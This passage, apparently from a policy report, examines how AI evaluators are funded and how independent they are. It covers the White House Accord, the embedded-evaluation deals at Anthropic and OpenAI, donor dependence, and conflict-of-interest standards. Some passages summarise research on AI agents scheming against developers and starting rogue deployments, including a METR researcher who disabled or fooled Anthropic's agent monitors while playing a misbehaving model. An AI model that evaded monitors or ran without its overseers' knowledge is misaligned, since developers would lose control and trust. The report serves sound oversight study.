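The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for such bills. More than half of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Olson expected large groups like this to be ineffective, but voting takes little effort and voters had to choose between candidates anyway. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The new version would override only state laws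 that are less strict. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and President Trump could veto the result.

### The White House Accord

Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe four layers:

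1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and specifies no testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the commitments are voluntary. An executive order from June also required little of developers. It asked agencies to design a scheme in which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days, and it ruled out compulsory licensing.

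At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to the end-of-year deadline for hiring their auditors. Each also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The Accord's one advantage over every bill in Congress is that it is already under way. An auditor who starts in January 2027 will be checking models about a year before Illinois requires audits. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell the government or the public what the auditor found. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would at least receive incident reports.

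## What frontier developers pay and the terms they set for evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord. Both now let outside evaluators work inside the company, and many of the terms are public. No law requires developers to do this, so each company decides how much to spend, whom to let in and what the evaluators can see.

### What developers spend

Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion in its work with Accenture, which averages $200 million a year over five years. That average is between 0.2% and about 1% of a leading AI company's yearly capital spending, which Koivula and Tlaie put at $19 billion to $100 billion.

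Only some of that money will produce findings that outsiders can use. Anthropic describes it as an investment in capacity, which could cover secure offices, software and Anthropic employees' time as well as evaluators' fees. Accenture's own $1 billion is a business investment. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can offer the same service to other developers.

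Other cash payments are much smaller.

| Payment | Amount | Share of $19 billion in capital spending | Who can use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investment in its work with Accenture | At least $200 million a year on average | 1.1% | Anthropic, and others if Accenture can publish |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | 0.04% | Anyone, once the researchers publish |
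| Average member's fee to the Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | $500,000 a year | 0.003% | Anyone for its guidance, members for shared information |

Developers also let researchers use their models for free. The credits and access that OpenAI and Anthropic are providing for British biosecurity work have a face value of up to £200 million, more than 30 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which developers bill for model use. An evaluator that runs thousands of tests may value such gifts as much as a grant.

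Anthropic has also paid outside organisations to write new tests. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* (2024) reports that it asked for tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction or manipulate people. It also wanted tests of scientific assistance, conversation in several languages and bias. This list is broader than most developers' safety testing, but none of the tests would examine Anthropic's own conduct.

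Google, Meta and Microsoft pay fees to the Frontier Model Forum, which Nvidia and xAI have not joined. All five companies except Microsoft signed the Accord, directly or through a parent company, so the signatories will soon have to pay for an outside auditor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the responsibility on each company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him telling companies not to release a product if they aren't confident that it is safe. Under that approach, nobody outside the company checks whether its confidence is justified.

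METR, the evaluator with the strongest right to publish, funds its work without Anthropic's money, while Accenture, which Anthropic pays, is one of the newer partners with more limited access and publication rights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. So for now, most of what Anthropic spends on outside evaluators is closer to internal safety testing than to a public good.

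### Anthropic's three tiers

Only METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from them because evaluators may also work for competitors. Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share even the architecture when the stakes justify it, after an internal review.

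Evaluators in the middle tier have much the same freedom to publish as METR but have less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out only narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the virus-research test, is in the lowest tier. It has published a trial review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access.

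New evaluators start at a low level so that they can show they can keep secrets and do the work. This precaution is reasonable because a leak could help criminals as well as competitors. But it also lets Anthropic reward evaluators with promotion, and SecureBio has to criticise Anthropic's report while hoping to be promoted.

The terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. NDTV cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had become more open. The day before the agreement became public, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. An evaluator that doesn't need the developer's money can refuse bad terms, which probably helped METR.

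### OpenAI's four pilots

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named four organisations that would work inside it. Their tasks differ:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
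- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help to fix problems.

Of the four firms, Goodfire is doing the work closest to ordinary safety work that OpenAI might do itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. The blogger thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

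Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms for evaluators. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from training and testing. They can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

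| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR pays for its own work; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and equipment |
| Who picks the evaluators | Anthropic picks the organisations | OpenAI picks the organisations and in many cases approves each team member |
| What is off limits | For METR: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Lower tiers see less | Internal messages on Slack, employees whom OpenAI has not approved, and whatever it withholds for reasons such as security |
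| Who can block publication | Anthropic, for the lowest tier. For METR it can only require listed redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models |
| What keeps it going | Anthropic's willingness, since no law requires it | New agreements, once Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are over |

### What the arrangements make possible

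An outsider can test a finished model without the developer's help, but only the developer can show how it trained the model and what went wrong during training. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compares this to the difference between reviewing someone's homework and seeing how they arrived at the answers. According to ITPro, OpenAI's assessors can receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the task. Most governments could not obtain these, however much they spent.

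Developers also benefit from embedded evaluation. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security points out that a model going rogue is a business risk. Finding a fault during training is likely to cost OpenAI less than another attack like the one on Hugging Face. This private benefit makes embedded evaluation an impure public good, and a developer may keep supporting it after public attention moves on.

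Outside reviewers have already published findings that developers might have preferred to keep quiet. On 22 October METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, found by one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. On 5 November METR published a review of what Anthropic had written about automating AI research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the findings alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. METR describes the November review as external, so it is evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but it does not test the embedded team.

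Thezvi, a critic of OpenAI, calls the four partners it chose for its pilots "good picks" and thinks people should welcome the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them. But OpenAI was under some pressure. It presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the Accord, and California sued it in the same month. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI.

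### How far OpenAI is from its September pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all.

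Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo can speak to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee can't easily report a problem quietly.

OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. This plan supports the view that the pilots are a first step, but OpenAI and Transluce have not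 settled its details.

The assessments also cover narrower subjects. METR's task at OpenAI covers one training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents. Thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic lists this check among its reasons for inviting evaluators in. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices as well as its models, so the two companies' terms differ more on this point than their announcements do.

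Three former OpenAI safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack said the pilots are a retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's promise.

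According to thezvi, the official reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether they were justified. Dismissed employees may judge a former employer harshly, but Transluce and Von Arx describe the limits on access in much the same way. Approved employees may also be less frank with assessors because of the dismissals, since they can't be sure which disclosures would get them fired.

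Anthropic and OpenAI have each let in few evaluators for the amount there is to check. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who are rotated. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will do about two person-years of work in total.

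Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. That was too little time for the amount of material they had, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

There are few evaluators because skilled people are scarce and each additional person could leak information, not because money is short. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including computing, a generous assumption for most occupations, Anthropic's $200 million would pay for 400 evaluators for a year.

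### The four kinds of payer bias

Developers have most influence over the choice of question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published the four areas it wanted assessors to cover, along with seven principles for their work, almost two months before it named them. Apollo will assess four claims that a developer would like to be true:

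1. Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are important, and Apollo will report which questions it couldn't assess. But the claims leave out OpenAI's lobbying and its influence over its users, as the models of developer-funded oversight predict.

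Transluce's task offers some protection, because it will check whether OpenAI's own tests cover the right behaviour. That check is closer to examining the regulator's list of pollutants in Gujarat than to remeasuring a chimney's emissions. Transluce's work would be more valuable if it could also examine how OpenAI uses the results, as the planned second assessment would allow.

Both developers also choose their assessors, which lets them avoid a strict one. OpenAI also approves individual staff. Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, but a nervous company could see a known critic as a security problem. Anthropic's deal with Accenture lets each side work with others, but Anthropic will choose its other assessors too.

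An evaluator can soften its findings to keep a client even if its fee doesn't depend on them. In their public letter, published on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, the AI researchers set three minimum conditions. According to The Straits Times, they asked for limits on evaluators' other business, limits on pay tied to findings, and a bar on frontier companies owning or governing evaluators.

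Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Nine months before the deal, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Suppose Accenture earns $100 million a year from evaluation and $500 million from helping companies adopt Claude. Even if a contract guaranteed the $100 million whatever the evaluators found, a damning report could still cost Accenture part of the $500 million.

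Leniency could also hurt Accenture, because the businesses and governments it advises across many industries would trust it less if it had cleared a model that later failed badly. But Moody's also had a reputation to protect, and S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay.

METR appears to meet all three of the letter's conditions. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics doubt its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's staff and investors and comes from the same AI safety movement. The conditions don't cover these social ties, which could make METR more lenient with Anthropic. Its evaluators may also share the movement's fear of powerful AI, though, which would give them reason to be strict.

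Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. Transluce wants a second assessment at OpenAI, and SecureBio could gain a higher access tier at Anthropic. These evaluators risk losing next year's access, much as a Gujarat auditor who reported honestly risked losing next year's fee. They have less to gain personally than the auditors did, but a non-profit that exists to examine frontier models can't easily do so without access.

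Of the published terms, those on publication protect readers best. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the wording of its own report. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers when redactions have weakened the evidence. The old Gujarat system included none of these rights.

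The remaining restrictions still matter because Transluce can't publish anything about the internal-only model it examines, and METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before their public release. If that model deceived its testers, the board's committee would find out without the public knowing.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If the records don't show it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report what she said, only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule does protect readers from rumours, since one employee can be mistaken.

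OpenAI's principles also ask for time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Computer security researchers commonly accept such delays because publicizing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A delay makes less sense for a finding about the company's conduct, which attackers can't exploit.

### A common fund

Anthropic requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on it, as Clubic points out, yet it pays Accenture directly. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for the pooled or government funding that its June 2026 framework for advanced AI proposed. The company also invites other frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators.

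Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers each pay $10 million to $50 million a year into a pool. Six companies would raise $60 million to $300 million a year, so the pool could cost them no more in total than the $200 million Anthropic already plans to spend. Anthropic would have to give up choosing the evaluator, which is the part of the arrangement that matters most for payer bias.

The first developer to join a pool that assigns evaluators would be at a disadvantage. If the pool sent strict evaluators to Anthropic while its competitors still chose their own, Anthropic could have the worst published record even if its models were the safest, and customers might not allow for the difference in evaluators. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to join. A law or agreement that took effect for all of them at once would remove that reason.

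A pool also needs managers whom the developers can't replace. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum now runs directly, lacks them. Government funding has a different weakness, because officials can block publication, as the American administration did with CAISI's assessments. A public body could write evaluators' right to publish into their contracts, though a later government might not renew them.

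Neither kind of fund would oblige a developer to admit evaluators. Factories in Gujarat had to admit whichever auditor the system assigned because a court had made audits compulsory. Without a similar legal duty, a developer could refuse access to any evaluator a pool chose. The European Commission already has the right to examine models sold in Europe, so it could test a pool with legal backing sooner than most governments if it had the staff. Until then, evaluators who want to work inside a developer without taking its money have to raise funds elsewhere.

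## The accounts of AI evaluators that live on donations

Evaluators that refuse developers' money mostly rely on donors. A major donor could therefore be the large stakeholder that pays when governments and developers pay too little.

American charities file a yearly tax return, but the public version usually leaves out who gave what, so evaluators' own donor lists matter too. METR has filed a return, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for models, publishes the date and amount of most donations it receives. Income is harder to follow at Apollo Research, which started in 2023 as a project within another charity, Rethink Priorities, and at Transluce, which launched in late 2024.

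### METR's sudden growth

METR received $13.6 million in contributions, 99.7% of its revenue, and spent $8.2 million, according to the summary of its 2024 tax return in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The $5.4 million surplus equals its entire net assets, so METR seems to have started the year without reserves. At that year's rate of spending, the surplus would have lasted about eight months.

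In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million from donors including the Gates Foundation, ELMA Philanthropies and MacKenzie Scott. That is more than all the contributions on METR's 2024 tax return, so METR must have recorded some of the money in other years.

In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to CNBC. This is five times what it received in all of 2024, and almost as much as Britain plans to spend on its AI Security Institute in a year. But these are promises that may cover several years, while the 2024 figure is one year's recorded income. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to a yearly rate of $142 million, which assumes that donors will keep promising money at the same rate. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If each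 costs $500,000 a year including computing, the commitments would last nearly three years.

METR now seems to have more trouble finding people than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Nobody listed on METR's 2024 tax return earned more than $275,000, including pay from related organisations, and AI companies offer good researchers far more.

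METR names many donors on its website, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. It doesn't list how much each gave, so outsiders can't work out the largest donor's share. METR may be withholding some of this deliberately, since its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects its confidentiality levels cover. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

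### The donor behind Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Almost all the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
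|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million | None | 100% |
| 2023 | $7.1 million | $0.1 million | 99% |
| 2024 | $4.1 million | $0.1 million | 98% |
| 2025 | $8.6 million | $1.4 million | 86% |
| 2026, to October | $26.1 million | $0.6 million | 98% |
| Total | $47.8 million | $2.2 million | 96% |

The latest general grant, in October 2026, was for $22,732,096, nearly as much as all of Coefficient Giving's earlier grants to Epoch. Such grants often cover several years, so the table shows when donors gave, not what Epoch had to spend each year. It leaves out a gift from Schmidt Sciences, whose size Epoch does not state, and paid work for clients such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even if that work had brought in $10 million, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied about 80% of the money.

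The next largest donors are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave $600,000. Together they gave 2.5%. They are hardly separate, because Tallinn supplies most of the money the fund gives away.

In the logarithmic model, one actor pays for everything and the rest give nothing. Epoch's accounts come close to that, but the whole field's do not. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch are 27% of the combined total of METR's commitments and Epoch's listed gifts for 2026, which is about $98 million. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its donors, but says it has many donors it doesn't name. If Coefficient Giving did provide some of METR's commitments, every $10 million would add about ten percentage points to its share. In 2024 the Audacious Project promised METR four times as much as Coefficient Giving gave Epoch, so another large source of money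 exists.

This is a rough estimate of Coefficient Giving's share of the field, since it covers only two organisations and counts promised money as well as grants. It also hides a difference between the two. METR could probably survive the loss of any one of its named donors, but Epoch would lose almost all its funding if Coefficient Giving left.

Small donors could not fill a gap of that size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, raised about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors in late 2025, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. More than half of the donors were new, which suggests that matching can attract new donors, although MIRI has no year without matching for comparison. Coefficient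 Giving's October grant to Epoch was over 12 times what those 350 donors gave.

Private investors are another possible source of money. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, announced $40 million in new funding in August 2026, according to CNBC. Its investors will want it to win customers, so it has little reason to study harms that no customer will pay to know about.

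### When FTX's fund collapsed

AI safety groups have already lost one major donor. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues started the FTX Future Fund to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By September it had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, and FTX went bankrupt the next day.

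Grantees that had hired people or signed leases because of those promises had to find other money quickly. Some also returned money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several projects for the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money), settled with the bankrupt company by repaying $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

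When a donor fails, a grantee can therefore lose more than the next payment. METR's reserve at the end of 2024 would have been enough to get through a pause in giving, but perhaps not to repay the past year's largest gift if required.

Open Philanthropy invited groups affected by the collapse to apply for help. It stepped in much faster than governments replaced American money for health surveillance, because it already had staff who knew the field. But when one large donor rescues another's grantees, the field depends more heavily on the remaining donor. If Coefficient Giving withdrew from AI work now, Epoch's list has no other donor of similar size that could help Epoch as Open Philanthropy helped FTX's grantees.

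### Why donors pay

Rich couples gain little for themselves from an independent test of a chatbot. Suppose a couple has $10 billion and a $20 million grant lowers by one in 10,000 the chance of an AI disaster that would wipe out their fortune. The expected benefit to their fortune is $1 million, so they fail Olson's test if they think only of themselves.

If the disaster would also cost everyone else $100 trillion, the same small reduction in risk is worth $10 billion to them. If the couple cares about strangers' losses 1% as much as their own, the grant is worth another $100 million to them, and they will pay for it alone. Their stake also includes losses in every country, whereas a government has to justify its spending to its own voters.

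A donor like this can make the group privileged, but nobody can predict from wealth, sales or GDP whether one will appear. Many billionaires give nothing to AI oversight. The donor's stake consists largely of concern for others and beliefs about how dangerous AI is, and either can change while the danger stays the same. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for AI assessments too small and unpredictable, and this helps to explain the unpredictability.

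Donors may also enjoy giving itself, which Andreoni calls a warm glow. If they cared only about the total amount of oversight, large commitments by others should lead them to give less. Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch two months after METR announced its $71 million and a month after Anthropic announced its plans with Accenture, which doesn't look like crowding out. But Epoch does different work from METR, and many donors probably came to value oversight more because of the events of the summer.

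METR reports to its supporters on what their money pays for. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

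For the same study, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, though monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large-scale tests, which at least one government unit uses.

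### What donors fund and what they leave out

Donors can steer research by attaching conditions to a grant, but about 93% of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch was general support, which lets Epoch choose its own questions. The other 7% or so went to named projects, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres.

Donors have more influence through choosing which organisations to fund. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, so even unrestricted donations to it pay for work on that danger. Its spring report to supporters covers models' abilities, their misbehaviour, the safeguards against it and the automation of AI research, but lists no work on developers' lobbying or their power over customers.

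Some foundations do pay for work on corporate power. According to Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round*, the MacArthur Foundation gave $2 million to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch was 11 times as large. Two grants can't show how donors divide their money overall, but they fit the prediction that the mix of oversight reflects the worries of whoever has the most to spend.

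Epoch's commercial work involves a more familiar kind of bias, toward the companies that pay for it. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, but Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model that did well on it. Epoch later conceded that it should have been more open. It now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to its data, and it seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes.

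### Fortunes that rise with AI companies

In September 2026 the blogger Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund METR through his foundations, and that this gives METR's evaluators a conflict of interest. Protos, which reported the claim without checking it, cites Forbes' estimate that Moskovitz and Tuna had put up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, a 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself.

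These replies answer the charge of personal enrichment, but the charity still has an interest of its own, because a foundation with valuable shares can give more away. If it does hold 0.8% of Anthropic, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost it over $700 million, about ten times METR's commitments. Still, Bass's chain of influence depends on Coefficient Giving or its founders paying METR, and METR's published list doesn't name them.

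Other donors have similar ties. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Jane Street bought some of the Anthropic shares that FTX's administrators sold in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, received about a quarter of the company's shares in its 2025 restructuring and has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. If it became a major funder of evaluators, their funding would depend on the value of a company they examine.

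Anthropic's employees may soon be able to give on a similar scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the company's shares now trade publicly, after what MIT Technology Review called a blockbuster sale. Its co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its staff care about AI safety. Their donations could greatly increase the budgets of small evaluators, but the donors' remaining wealth would depend on what those evaluators find.

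Epoch AI invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects them to gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when it thinks its work will matter most. This makes sense for rapid progress but less so for an AI disaster, which could lower the value of these shares and make independent research more urgent at the same time. Donors whose wealth is in AI would face the same problem.

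### METR's rules on conflicts of interest

METR has become stricter about whose money it accepts. In an earlier appeal for donations, it was open to gifts from AI companies' employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Now, METR's *Why donate?* rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR still takes no money from the companies themselves.

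The ban excludes many of the people who understand METR's work best and are rich enough to fund it. Its wording doesn't mention former employees or outside investors with shares in the same companies.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict. If this would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust" in the assessment, the conflict is a problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies that test to METR and its partners in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that campaigns for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. For instance, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce.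 He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors financed the groups that checked on oil companies.

METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also objects that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

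These ties don't show that anyone softened a finding, and METR has told the public about weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. Bak-Coleman replies that evaluators also need the public's trust, which depends on how independent they look. This seems right for work meant to reassure people who can't check it themselves.

### The gaps in AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman compares it with the rules of medical and scientific journals. He finds several gaps in AEF-1, although it runs to about 19 pages and the main medical editors' policy on conflicts of interest takes about one.

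AEF-1 asks only whether evaluators "simultaneously" work for the company under assessment or a direct competitor, which leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there at the time, yet the checklist could truthfully record "No". To its credit, METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report. In another case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention his previous job.

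The standard also bars financial control by the company under assessment but not by its competitors. American heart specialists' guidelines treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and panel members who have one can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't stop it from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing published shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The danger here would be an assessment that is too harsh, since a competitor might like to see OpenAI do badly.

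Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that the standard can't prevent an evaluator from hoping for future access. No conflict-of-interest form can solve the access problem, because the developer decides whom to let back in. The gap in disclosing donors' stakes is easier to fix, and so is the question about employment, which the forum could extend to the previous four years and to any job talks under way.

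Banning donors who own AI shares would be unworkable now that Anthropic is a public company, because almost any foundation or pension saver may soon own a few through an index fund. Evaluators could instead publish the size of each major gift and ask the donor to declare any large holding in a company the evaluator assesses. METR already names its donors, and Epoch already publishes the sums it receives.
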